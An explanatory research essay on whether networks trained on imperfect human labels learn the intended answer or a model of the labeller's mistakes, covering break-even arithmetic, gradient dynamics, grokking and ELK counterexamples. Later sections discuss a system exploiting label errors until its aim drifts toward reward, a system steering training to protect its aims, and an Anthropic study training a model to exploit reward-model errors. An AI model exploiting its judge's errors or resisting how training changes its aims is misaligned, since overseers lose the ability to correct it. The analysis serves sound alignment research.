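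Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, training small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on three kinds of artificial task. In the simplest, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the network predicts the next ball. It can memorise the contents of the urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it can use a general method that works for any urn, estimating the mixture from the balls drawn so far. Memorising gives the lower training loss but takes a longer description, which grows with the number of urns.

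For intermediate numbers of urns, the networks first behaved like the general method and later like the memorising one. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the odds between the two with

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the difference in loss, and ΔK^β is the difference in complexity after they raise each method's compressed size to a power β. They fitted only the three constants α, β and γ. The odds they calculated had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the networks' actual position between the two methods, across all three kinds of task.

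This is good evidence that transformers can trade loss against description length much as the break-even argument requires. The memorising method is comparable to a labeller model because it is more complex and fits the training data better. But its advantage is spread over ordinary sequences, whereas a labeller model's advantage comes from a few rare examples.

The formula also differs from the simple break-even rule in a way that favours the intended model. In the simple rule, evidence adds up in proportion to the data. In the transformers it added up more slowly, as N^(1−α), which makes the crossing time proportional to

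(ΔK^β / ΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose for illustration that α is ½, so that halving the saving makes the crossing four times as late. When the mistake rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the saving H(e) shrinks by a factor of seven and the crossing comes fifty times as late. The number of mistakes needed rises fivefold, whereas in the table it fell. The rule that only the number of mistakes matters therefore holds only if evidence grows in proportion to the data. Wurgaft and colleagues note that if two methods give almost the same predictions, the crossing time can approach infinity, so the general method persists however long training lasts. An intended model and a labeller model that differ on one label in a hundred come close to this case.

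Increasing model size has the opposite effect. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the networks' layers, memorising became dominant under more conditions, and the fitted β fell. They suggest that larger models may penalise complexity less. If this also holds for learning a model of the labeller, a larger network has a lower effective K and can also predict more of the mistakes.

The trade-off also appears when a system learns from rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning. It reports transitions in which regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, drops quickly while the estimated learning coefficient jumps. Turner had objected that his diamond-seeking system has rewards and no labels. This result makes that difference seem less important, although it does not involve mistaken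 rewards.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

These calculations assume that each example is new and independent, as Watanabe's derivation does, but real datasets contain many near-copies. If someone cuts a video of one room into fifty clips and the labeller misses the same chair in all of them, the dataset has fifty wrong labels but little more evidence about the labeller than one clip would give. Training on the same data several times also adds no new examples, though it gives a network more opportunity to memorise individual mistakes. A dataset with 1,110 wrong labels may therefore be well short of break-even.

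Watanabe's expansion also needs a technical condition that can fail when no setting of the parameters exactly reproduces the true source of the data. If the condition fails, the free energy behaves differently. Surely no setting exactly reproduces human labelling, which is another reason the log n term is an approximation.

A fixed K is also doubtful because a network that already has part of a model of people can reuse that part to predict its labeller. The benefit of predicting labelling mistakes then has to outweigh only the rest of K.

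The most direct objection is to the assumption that training behaves like Bayesian inference. In a comment on *a problem and three ideas*, Christiano's 2021 proposal, the reader who doubted that a network can "spend bits" explained that spending B bits on a finite list of models would mean narrowing it to one part in 2^B. A learner could do this by drawing models at random and discarding those that fail, but gradient descent cannot jump to a better model far away.

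The reply about the Gaussian prior answers the same reader's narrower question of how a distance can be added to a loss measured in bits. It does not show that gradient descent finds the model that this prior and the data together favour.

The polygons show that training may not reach the solution the Bayesian distribution favours. Besides sampling from that distribution, Chen and colleagues trained their network with stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. They used 1,000 examples, well past the crossing at 601. The network went through several other transitions, and each time the loss fell and the estimated complexity rose, as the theory would suggest. But they never saw it change from pentagon to hexagon. They point out that the two regions may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss, and that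 the change might still happen with a low probability at each step.

Newer work tries to connect the theory more closely to training. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of the network's current parameters as a small Bayesian model and studies how the network behaves at that point in training, without assuming that gradient descent has compared all the regions. For the same reason, this approach cannot use the break-even point to predict when a network will switch. A dataset may contain more than enough predictable mistakes to make the labeller model the shorter description, while training stays with the intended model because no downhill path leads from it to the labeller model.

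## What a rare mistake does to gradient descent, early and late in training

The break-even point compares two finished models, but each step of gradient descent depends only on the slope of the loss at the network's current parameters. The effect of a wrong label therefore depends on what the network already gets right. The same mistake has almost no effect at the start of training and a much larger effect later.

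### The push from each label

Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that 1% of the labels are wrong. The push on a weight, meaning the direction and speed at which gradient descent moves it, is

(label − probability) × input,

which is the textbook gradient with its sign reversed. Consider three features that a classifier might use. The truth feature points to the right answer on every question. The mistake feature is zero unless the labeller is wrong, and then it points to the wrong answer, so it acts as an ideal error rule. The labeller feature points to whatever answer the labeller will give.

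At the start of training, the classifier gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so every label pushes by 0.5. Correct labels push the truth feature's weight up and wrong ones push it down, for an average push of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.49. Only the wrong labels push the mistake feature's weight, so its average push is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is 1/98 as large.

As the weight on the truth feature grows, each correct label pushes it up less. A model that cannot predict the mistakes settles at 99% confidence, where each correct label pushes by 0.01 and each wrong one by 0.99. Weighted by frequency, the two groups contribute 0.0099 each in opposite directions and cancel. Nothing cancels the push on the mistake feature, which is now 0.0099, about twice its initial size.

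In the invented dataset, all the mistakes fall on hard questions, so a model can learn to be 80% confident on those and certain on the rest. The push on the mistake feature is then 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. This is about a fifth weaker than when the model is 99% confident on every question, but the feature now has to overturn odds of four to one instead of 99 to one.

| Average push on | At the start, 50% confident | Settled at 99% on every question | Settled at 80% on hard questions |
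|---|---|---|---|
| Truth feature | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake feature | 0.005 | 0.0099 | 0.008 |
| Labeller feature | 0.50 | 0.0198 | 0.016 |

The ratio of 98 to 1 applies only to predicting mistakes. A labeller model also gives the right answer on the 99% of questions that are labelled correctly, and there it gets the same push as the intended model. If a network could use either feature from the start, the labeller feature would have a 2% lead.

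As the mistake feature's weight grows, it leaves the intended model in place everywhere except on the mistakes. The wrong labels pull less on the truth feature, so the truth feature's weight rises a little further. The labeller feature, by contrast, gradually replaces the intended model. Once its weight reaches 1 in a classifier that had settled at 99%, the correct labels push the truth feature's weight up by only 0.0037, while the wrong labels still push it down by 0.0097, so training shrinks it.

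How long this takes depends on the size of the steps. If the weights on the truth and mistake features both start at zero, and each step moves them by 0.1 times the average push, the classifier passes 90% confidence on ordinary questions after about 110 steps. It needs more than 6,000 steps before it gives the labeller's wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, even though the mistake feature identifies the mistakes perfectly. If training ends between those two points, the model gives the correct answer on questions where it could have predicted the labeller's error.

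A less reliable feature starts even further behind. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction f of the questions, and the labeller gets a share q of those wrong. If the model's confidence in the right answer is p, the push towards the wrong answer is

f × (p + q − 1).

This push is positive only when the model's confidence exceeds the labeller's accuracy on those questions. At the start, a feature that marks questions the labeller gets wrong half the time has no push. A feature that marks all hard questions, where the labeller is wrong one time in five, has a negative push, so training first uses it to strengthen the right answer. Both pushes turn positive by the time confidence reaches 99%.

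Two simplifications matter here. The first is that the features already exist. In a layered network, the gradient for the layers that compute a feature is proportional to the weight that later layers give it, so a feature develops slowly while nothing uses it. The second is that training uses plain gradient descent. Many engineers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradient, which helps parameters with small gradients. If training uses one example at a time, Adam reduces the initial ratio of the two weights' speeds from 98 to 1 to about 10 to 1. If each step averages over the whole dataset, the weights start moving at nearly the same speed.

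### Patterns first, exceptions later

The early experiments on the order of learning used random mistakes. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training data with noise, using random labels in one version and random pixels in another. With random labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted all their training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest.

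The networks' behaviour also became more complex as they moved from fitting the real pattern to fitting the noise. Arpit and colleagues measured complexity by the share of images for which a change too small for a person to notice could alter the network's answer, and that share rose greatly.

In a separate test, a network was trained for a single pass through the data from 100 different random starting points. On real data, it classified many images correctly nearly every time and many others wrongly nearly every time. When the images were noise, they differed much less in how often the network got them right. So real data contains examples that are consistently harder for a network. If people also find these examples hard, a network learns most of the labeller's mistakes late in training.

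In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images. Later it predicted their wrong labels instead.

They then proved that a linear classifier separating two clouds of points goes through the same two phases. Like the table, the proof follows the gap between the predicted probability and the label. At first the gap is about the same size for every example, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the gradient. The gap then shrinks for correct labels and grows for wrong ones, until the wrong labels dominate the gradient and the classifier memorises them all.

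The theorem holds for any share of random labels, so it covers a mistake rate of 1%. With two possible answers, that rate corresponds to redrawing 2% of the labels at random. But the theorem then requires the data to have more than 99 dimensions for every 100 examples, which would be over 99,000 dimensions for the invented dataset. The classifier uses these dimensions to fit the mistakes one by one, in directions unrelated to the correct answers.

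Random slips are therefore at a disadvantage early in training, because they are in the minority and conflict with one another. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, attributes much of the delay in memorising them to this conflict, because gradients from noisy examples point in inconsistent directions and partly cancel, while examples that share a real pattern push the same way. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) gives a similar account, in which the correct labels dominate the overall gradient at first, and the network then memorises the wrong ones and loses some of its earlier accuracy.

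Predictable mistakes have only the first disadvantage. If twenty labels leave out a half-hidden chair, all twenty push the network in the same direction. A network would probably learn the truth first, then the common kinds of predictable mistake, and the individual slips last.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) comes closest to testing this. It compares new human labels for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with artificial noise that confuses the classes at the same rates. An image counted as memorised when the network gave a label a probability above 0.95. At the same noise level, the networks memorised the human mistakes more easily than the artificial ones. The paper's explanation is that people tend to mislabel images that are misleading or ambiguous.

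So the training pressure depends on more than the mistake rate, and results from random flips probably understate how quickly networks learn human errors. The comparison does not isolate the effect of predictability, though, because an ambiguous image also offers weaker evidence for the true class, which makes the wrong label easier to learn. A network that reproduces wrong labels on its training images may still fail to predict the labeller's mistakes on new ones.

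Current methods for noisy data still rely on the order of learning. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), many of them use the "small-loss hypothesis", the assumption that an example whose loss stays low very probably has a correct label. This works for slips, whose loss stays high until the network memorises them, but less well for predictable mistakes. Once a network has learned to leave out half-hidden chairs, a count that omits them has a low loss and the method accepts it as clean, while a correct count that includes them has a high loss and looks like an error. To avoid this, the method would have to select its examples before the network learns the rule.

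A model can change its method late in training even without noise. The transformers that Wurgaft and colleagues trained on urns did so, although every example was valid.

### Features that run out of gradient

Once a network answers an example confidently and correctly, that example hardly changes the weights, so the network may never learn other features that would have helped with it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for this. In its simplified case, one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only a fraction of them. The frequent feature reduces the gradient available to the rare one, so the network learns the rare one more slowly.

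Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated the effect by training a small network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. Pezeshki and colleagues then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate them, and the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, the Adam optimizer, a different architecture and common methods for preventing overfitting all failed to restore the curved boundary.

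They also proved a version of this for two features that explain partly overlapping sets of examples. If the first feature is stronger than the second, strengthening it further lowers the network's final response to the second. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output depends almost linearly on its parameters. Neither the proof nor the experiment with the curved groups included wrong labels.

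Turner relies on gradient starvation in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the training story in which Wentworth found a fatal flaw. The system's concept of a diamond already leads it to rewards, and Turner expects this to starve more alien concepts of the gradient they would need to replace it. This is partly why he expects the concept of looking like a diamond to remain weak. One reader doubted that starvation would keep the alien concepts out, and thought the system's own wish to keep its diamond concept might be the only thing preventing a steady drift towards stranger and more effective concepts.

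The arithmetic supports Turner for the 99% of the data that is labelled correctly. Once the truth feature has settled, those examples contribute almost nothing to the push on the labeller feature, which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.0198. But starvation happens only on examples that the first feature already fits, and on a mislabelled example the truth feature predicts a different label from the one given. Each mislabelled example therefore still pushes at nearly full strength. In the experiment with the two curved groups, longer training changed nothing because the first feature had already brought the loss almost to zero. An intended model can't bring the loss that low when some of its training labels are wrong.

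Gradient starvation is a better protection against the full labeller model once the network has a rule that predicts the labeller's mistakes. Whatever predicts the mistakes first removes most of the gradient for anything else that predicts them, and the network is likely to learn a short rule before a model of a person. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong, and the rule gives the labeller's wrong answer a probability of 0.9 on every mistake. Each wrong label then pushes by 0.1 instead of 0.99, and the push from mistakes, averaged over all labels, falls from 0.0099 to 0.001. Only the kinds of mistake that existing rules miss still push at full strength.

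### When a list of exceptions costs too much

Quintin Pope objected that networks readily memorise exceptions to a simple rule. How long they keep doing this may depend on the number of exceptions. Research on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later finds a general solution, offers a way to think about this.

Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, compare two circuits, or sets of connections, inside one network: one that memorises the training examples and one that computes the answer by a general method. Training includes weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step. This favours the more efficient circuit, the one that produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters. The memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it has to change with nearly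 every new example, while the general circuit can stay the same. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues expect the network to go on memorising well below that size and to switch to the general solution well above it.

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) varied network size as well as the amount of training data. The task was modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Networks with wider hidden layers needed less data to reach near-perfect accuracy on held-out sums, so their critical dataset size was smaller.

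In modular addition, all the labels are correct and both circuits fit them. When a labeller makes mistakes, the corresponding comparison is between two models that both reproduce the wrong labels. One is the intended model with a memorised list of exceptions, and the other uses a rule to predict the mistakes. The list gets longer with every mistake, but a rule about half-covered chairs stays the same size whether the labeller misses ten chairs or a thousand. Pope's point should therefore hold while mistakes of one kind are few, and weight decay should favour a rule once there are many. The number of mistakes of each kind matters here, as it did for the break-even point. If the result on network size carries over, a larger network would switch from the list to the rule after fewer mistakes.

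Random labelling mistakes have no such critical number, because no rule predicts them. A network can either memorise them or fail to fit them, and weight decay discourages memorising.

Varma and colleagues also predict "ungrokking", in which a network that already has the general solution returns to memorising if its training continues on a dataset well below the critical size. The data and the weight decay then determine the result, whatever the network learned first. An intended model learned early may therefore not be permanent, but the same may be true of error rules. If later training data no longer contained mistakes of one kind, weight decay would erode the rule that predicted them.

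### Which comes first, the aim or the model of the labeller

Turner's story relies on path dependence, where what a system learns early changes what it learns later. His system already has a concept of diamonds but has never seen how people decide when to reward it, so the first rewards should attach to the diamond concept. In the same post, Turner cites a study in which networks of different designs learned the examples in image and text benchmarks in a similar order. Stronger networks first learned the same examples as weaker ones, then learned more.

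A commenter accepted this beginning and described two ways the story could continue. In one, the system comes to value diamonds, then forms a representation of its training process, including how the labels go wrong. It exploits the cases where the label doesn't match the diamond concept, and the rewards strengthen whatever in the system aims at the label. Eventually that aim outweighs the value it places on diamonds.

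In the other sequence, the system comes to value diamonds, and plans to keep valuing them, before it learns how the labels go wrong. When it learns this, it can foresee that exploiting the errors would change its aims, so it avoids exploiting them and the same imperfect labels do no lasting damage.

The outcome depends on whether a model first learns how the labels work or first learns to control how training changes its aims. One reply called the argument valid but thought the second order unlikely. Controlling training in this way is a very advanced ability, and training rewards it only weakly. Learning how the labels work seems simpler and is rewarded more directly, so it should happen much earlier.

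Another participant expected the reverse. A system that constantly predicts its future observations must also predict its own behaviour, which gives it a reason to model its own aims early. It could also learn about unwanted changes in values, such as addiction, from human writing. Information about the labelling process is scarcer, more complicated and less useful for anything else. Others thought that the second sequence might not need sophisticated self-control. If the system just kept pursuing diamonds, as it already does, that alone would deprive the competing aim of gradient.

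Knowing about the danger may not be enough to avoid it. One commenter reported thinking "don't open this webpage" because it would likely affect their values, and said that the thought only sometimes works.

A reader who listed gaps in Turner's story also doubted that path dependence is strong enough for either sequence to matter. The reader suspected that it is large in small networks and nearly vanishes in very large ones, where each gradient step changes the parameters so little that the loss behaves almost linearly. However, people usually train larger networks on more data, which might restore it. The reader also asked why gradient descent would build on the concept that is already successful, when each step strengthens every input that would have helped. To the reader, it seemed too good to be true that gradient descent would differ from ideal Bayesian learning in exactly the way alignment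 needs. Turner replied that seeming too good to be true doesn't make the idea false, and that an effective learning method may well have convenient properties.

The gradient calculation supports the opening that the two sequences share, because the model learns the truth feature first by a wide margin. After that, the calculation favours the drift, at least for a model that learns from a fixed set of labelled questions. Such a model trains on the wrong label whatever it has learned about its labeller, and the push depends only on the gap between its probability and the label. The second sequence needs a system whose own choices affect what it trains on, as Turner's does.

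A network that has already learned from human writing may have the material for both capabilities before its first label. Training would then need to do little to build the features in the table, which also changes the dispute over timing. No one in the discussion reported measuring which capability a network acquires first.

### Stopping early and seeing each example once

If training produces the intended model first, one response is to stop there. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) notes that early stopping may be useful with noisy labels because networks memorise them late. In the two-feature calculation, the window for stopping is wide, from about 110 steps to more than 6,000.

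It is hard to know when to stop training. People usually stop when the loss on held-out examples stops falling. If a network memorises random slips, this loss rises, because the held-out labels contain different slips. But if the same labeller produced both sets of labels, predictable mistakes follow the same pattern in both. A network that learns to predict them improves on the held-out labels too, so people following the usual rule would keep training. To detect that the network is learning these mistakes, they would need held-out labels without them.

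Stopping training early also has a drawback, because networks learn hard examples late. If training stops before the network learns the labeller's mistakes, it may also stop before the network can answer the questions the labeller gets wrong.

In the first of the commenter's sequences, early stopping helps if it happens before the system starts to exploit the errors. In the second, early stopping is unnecessary, and it could do harm if someone later resumes training. The system would then encounter the remaining mistakes before it had settled on keeping its aim, which would have protected it.

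Single-pass training uses each example only once, so memorising a slip cannot lower the network's loss later in training. The late phase that Arpit and Liu and their colleagues observed came from repeated passes over the same wrong labels. But a predictable mistake recurs in new examples of the same kind, so the pressure to learn it remains even in a single pass.

Training for only one pass limits how long the pressure lasts. After the two-feature classifier goes through the 100,000 invented questions once, one at a time, with a step size of 0.001, it is about 98% confident on ordinary questions. Where the labeller is predictably wrong, the classifier still gives the right answer a probability of about 96%. The wrong answer would become the more likely one after between six and seven passes, or after a single pass through six or seven times as many fresh questions with the same kinds of mistake.

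In the commenter's first sequence, the drift may not go far during a single pass over a modest dataset, but a very large dataset gives it as much time as many repetitions would. The second sequence depends less on the number of passes than on what the system has learned by the time the mistakes arrive. If mistakes are spread evenly through a single pass, the first ones arrive before the system has settled on any aim, but each mistake also has the least influence then, compared with the correct labels around it.

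## What a model of the labeller costs to describe and to run

The break-even table is based on the assumption that the labeller model takes 9,000 more bits to describe than the intended model. In an example from Christiano's 2021 proposal, the labeller model instead takes 9,000 fewer bits, so it has an advantage even before the labeller makes any mistakes, and each predictable mistake increases that advantage.

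### A pointer against a dictionary

In the example, both models contain the same model of the world, which takes a trillion bits to describe. The intended model needs another 10,000 bits to turn its information about the world into answers in English. The labeller model needs only another 1,000. Christiano chose these figures to illustrate an argument and did not measure them.

He argues that the two differ because a good enough model of the world already contains people. If it can predict what people will say, it must already connect their words to the things they talk about. The labeller model can use that connection, so it only has to point to one part of the world model, the answer that is about to enter the training set. The intended model needs its own rules for connecting words to the world. These rules are long because much of what words mean follows no pattern that would shorten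 them. In effect, the intended model specifies the language twice, once inside its model of people and again in its rules for answering.

At eight bits per character, 1,000 bits is 125 characters of plain text and 10,000 bits is about 200 words. Two hundred words seems far too few to specify the meaning of a whole language, so the gap could be much larger than 9,000 bits. But the pointer may also need more than 1,000 bits, because it has to pick out what the labeller writes down rather than what the labeller privately believes or what a supervisor later corrects.

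With these figures, s × n > d holds for every n, because d is negative. More correct labels from the same labeller do not reduce the intended model's disadvantage, since the labeller model predicts them equally well. To overcome it, the intended model would need about 2,840 examples where the label is right but the labeller model predicts a mistake, if each model gives its own answer a probability of 0.9. If the labeller model predicts its labeller accurately, such examples will never occur unless someone else supplies the labels.

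### When the translation grows and the person does not

Christiano and colleagues begin their discussion of complexity with the opposite intuition. They picture the AI system's knowledge and the person's knowledge as two Bayes nets, networks of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The system's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The intended model translates by finding the points where the diamond is and reporting which of the person's categories they fall into.

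The intended model therefore needs a definition of each human concept in the system's terms. The labeller model needs the person's whole net, including how the concepts depend on one another, and a procedure for reasoning with it, so a penalty on complexity should favour the intended model. The advantage should be greatest if the model answers only one narrow type of question, because the intended model then needs only a few definitions, while the labeller model still needs the whole net and the reasoning procedure.

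Christiano and colleagues reject this as a guarantee. The model of the labeller stays the same length however large the system becomes, because the person doesn't change, but the translation gets longer as the system's concepts get further from the person's. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the system represents rigid bodies, fairly simple rules are enough to count them. If it represents molecules instead, or atoms, or fields, the rules get longer with each step, and at some point they take more bits than a model of the person. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic and that the progression can't continue indefinitely, since the physical world has finite complexity. But they find it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing networks.

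A more exact example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The system tracks individual cells, but people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The intended model must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while the labeller model needs only people's rules for how objects behave.

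As the objects get larger, the stored patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules of behaviour grow more slowly. A pattern of a million cells with no regularity could take a million bits to specify, but the description "moves diagonally at a steady speed" is the same length for a large object as for a small one. Checking for a pattern also takes longer as the number of cells grows. A model of the labeller can therefore become both shorter and faster than storing and checking patterns. This assumes that what people see becomes coarser as the objects grow. If people had to process every cell, predicting their answers would become slower too.

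The system's own model in this case is tiny because three rules govern everything. Translation is complex because cells are so different from objects, so a larger network makes it more complex only if the network's concepts are less like human ones. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether larger networks have such concepts. They think large language models may reason mostly in human concepts that researchers have yet to identify, but may also reason partly in ways that have no short explanation, and may become harder to understand as their abilities grow.

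The 2021 proposal assumed that the labeller model reuses a model of people that the network already has. Christiano and colleagues do not need this assumption, because in their counterexamples a labeller model that learns about people from scratch can still be shorter than the translation. Preventing this reuse would therefore not be enough to make the intended model simpler than the labeller model.

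### Sentences in the network's own concepts

In Turner's diamond story, by contrast, the system starts with the concept of a diamond but no finished model of the labeller, so training would have to produce one. Turner saw no reason for that to happen when training could simply connect the diamond concept to the system's decisions.

Wentworth replied that this compares the wrong things. The goal "approach diamonds" requires the concept "diamond", a concept of approaching, and a concept of the system itself, or at least of the character it controls. The system has to build such a goal from simpler concepts, as a sentence is built from words. The comparison should therefore be between the lengths of the intended goal and its rival when both are expressed in the system's own concepts, and neither will be a single concept. The rival can also be one of the simple error patterns from his reply to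 Pope, which may have a short description in those concepts.

As a rough estimate, if a network has 100,000 concepts, naming one takes about 16.6 bits. At one concept per word, the ten-word rule "Leave out any chair that is more than half covered" takes about 166 bits. The rule saves 2.3 bits per mistake on hard questions, so it offsets its own length after about 72 mistakes of this kind. At the same rate, Christiano's 1,000-bit pointer would be about 60 words long, and his 10,000-bit translation about 600.

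If the network already has a concept of its labeller, "what the labeller will write" takes five words, or 83 bits. If it doesn't, the description has to define "labeller" using other concepts, which could take thousands of bits. Acquiring that one concept can therefore shorten the description by more bits than the network could save by predicting every mistake in a modest dataset. Turner and Christiano could both be right, about different networks or about different stages of one network's training.

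| | Network's concepts are close to human ones | Network's concepts are far from human ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network has no model of the labeller yet | Intended model is cheaper, as in Turner's story | Both are expensive; the labeller model becomes cheaper if the distance is large enough |
| Network already has a model of the labeller | Both are cheap, and either could be shorter | Labeller model is cheaper, as in Christiano's example |

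A language model trained on human writing is probably nearest the lower left cell, although it has less information about its particular labellers than about people in general. If both descriptions are short, they may differ in length by only a few hundred bits, so even a few hundred predictable mistakes could decide the outcome.

### Rules one at a time or the labeller all at once

Wentworth's point about short sentences favours error rules. In the break-even calculation, a 9,000-bit labeller model took fewer bits than a set of 300-bit rules only when there were more than 30 kinds of mistake. That assumed the network would learn a rule for every kind. But a few kinds of mistake are probably common and many others rare, and a rule for a rare kind may never save as many bits as it adds.

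Suppose the labeller makes 200 kinds of mistake, with the second most common occurring half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Of the 1,000 mistakes in the invented dataset of 100,000 questions, the most common kind accounts for 170 and the rarest for less than one. If each rule takes 300 bits to describe, only the rule for the most common kind is worth including. The other 830 mistakes are just as predictable, but each kind is too rare for its rule to save 300 bits.

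A labeller model takes the same number of bits to describe however many kinds of mistake there are, so it can predict the rare ones without getting longer. If it takes 9,000 bits and predicts every mistake, it beats the best set of rules once the dataset reaches about 290,000 questions. At that size, the best set has rules for only the four most common kinds of mistake, which make up 35% of all mistakes. Without the rules, the labeller model would save as many bits as it takes to describe at 249,000 questions, so the rules raise the required dataset size by about a sixth. With only ten equally common kinds of mistake, the labeller model did not beat the rules at any dataset size.

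The mistake rate is 1% in both cases, and the many rare kinds of mistake make the difference.

This calculation favours the labeller model, because predicting a kind of mistake that occurs once in 100,000 questions takes a very good model of the person. It also treats the rules as separate, but a network could merge rules about hidden chairs, doors and tools into a single statement that the labeller does not look behind things. Each merge saves bits and moves the network closer to a model of the labeller, without requiring a switch from one solution to the other.

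### A model taught about 52 errors

An experiment from the AI company Anthropic shows how easily a network can connect many errors when it already has a description of them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit a flawed judge so that other teams could practise finding out what was wrong with the model (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The judge, which takes the place of the labeller here, was a reward model, a network that imitates human ratings and supplies the reward during training.

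The researchers invented 52 errors for reward models to make, such as rating recipes higher if they contained chocolate, even where it did not belong, or preferring Python code with an unusual style of variable name. They then generated 522,670 documents, including news articles, abstracts and company memos, set in a fictional world where an Oxford study had discovered these errors. According to the documents, users disliked the behaviour that reward models preferred. Before training on the documents, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about this world an average probability of 42%. After training, the average was 90%.

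Marks and colleagues next trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and held back the other five. One of the five was giving higher scores to poems followed by extra rhymes about the poem itself. They first trained on example answers that exploited the 47, leaving out every example where one of the five could have applied. Then they used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward that had the 47 errors and was unaffected by whether the model exploited the other five. The table gives the share of suitable occasions on which the model exploited the fictional reward models' errors.

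| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates are above zero because ordinary answers sometimes do these things anyway, such as putting chocolate in a recipe.

The model's rate of exploiting the held-out errors rose from about 20% to 45%, although nothing in that part of the training rewarded those errors. If the model had learned 47 separate error rules, the rate should have stayed near 20%. A single general tendency to do what reward models rate highly, combined with the facts from the documents, explains the rise better because it covers all 52 errors. Two other ways of dividing the errors gave similar results, and a model that was not trained on the documents exploited the errors substantially less.

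The model also applied errors that it had just read about. Marks and colleagues gave it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as a preference for blocks of code, and then asked it about a different article. By the end of training, the model was more likely to follow this preference in its answer if the article reporting it attributed it to reward models than to another group, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Before the training on example answers, the attribution made almost no difference.

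The row for the model after document training is as informative about the dispute over description cost as the last row. By then the model had learned the facts about reward models, but it exploited the errors hardly more often than before. It took further training to make the model answer according to its description of the labeller, though only one pass over the examples and 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The model had already done the harder part, learning the description, while it was learning to predict documents. Ordinary language models are in a similar position when training on labels begins.

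In the experiment, 40,901 of the 74,177 example answers (55%) exploited at least one error, so it does not show that one wrong label in a hundred would have the same effect. The researchers also left out any real reward model during reinforcement learning, because real ones penalise these behaviours. As a result, a good answer that exploited no error received no reward for being good. The experiment therefore had no equivalent to the 99% of labels that support the intended model in the invented dataset.

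The documents also stated each error in words and attributed all of them to one named type of judge. A labeller's real mistakes come without that explanation, so a network would have to infer from scattered examples that the same person missed a chair and misread a document. Even with the explanation, the model exploited the held-out errors on fewer than half of the suitable occasions, so it had learned only a partial model of its judge.

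### Short programs and small circuits

A labeller model with a short description can still be slow to run. According to Christiano's 2015 post "Two Kinds of Generalization", a learner that favours short programs therefore tends towards reasoning about the human, while one that favours small circuits tends towards reasoning as the human does.

The length of a program does not depend on how many steps it takes to run, so an instruction to simulate a person for an hour is hardly longer than an instruction to simulate one for a second. A circuit needs a separate component for every operation, so a longer simulation requires a larger circuit. Suppose the task is to recognise apples in pictures from human labels. A learner that favours short programs could use one that picks out the person in a model of the world and works out what that person would write. A learner that favours small circuits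 would do better to look for round, red shapes directly, without representing anyone's eyes, beliefs or motives.

Neural networks have some properties of circuits and some of programs. Like a circuit, a network that passes a picture once through a fixed stack of layers can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. A language model reuses its parameters for every word it writes, so it can also run a short procedure for a long time.

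A preference for small circuits does not guarantee correct answers, because people take shortcuts too. A hasty labeller counts only the chairs that stand out. A network that uses the same shortcut makes the same mistake, with very little computation and no model of the labeller. It has learned an error rule, which in this case takes less computation to run than the correct count.

### The computation penalty and its counterexamples

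Christiano and colleagues consider adding a penalty on computation to the training loss. The labeller model has to work through the person's whole Bayes net to answer even one simple question, but the intended model may be able to look up the answer, because the system already worked out what is going on when it made its predictions.

However, looking things up also gets slower as the system grows. If its net has ten trillion variables, almost any question may require checking many of them, while a fixed procedure for imitating a person takes the same time as before. The intended model can still be faster if the labeller model has to solve hard problems that the system has already solved for other purposes, because the intended model can reuse those solutions.

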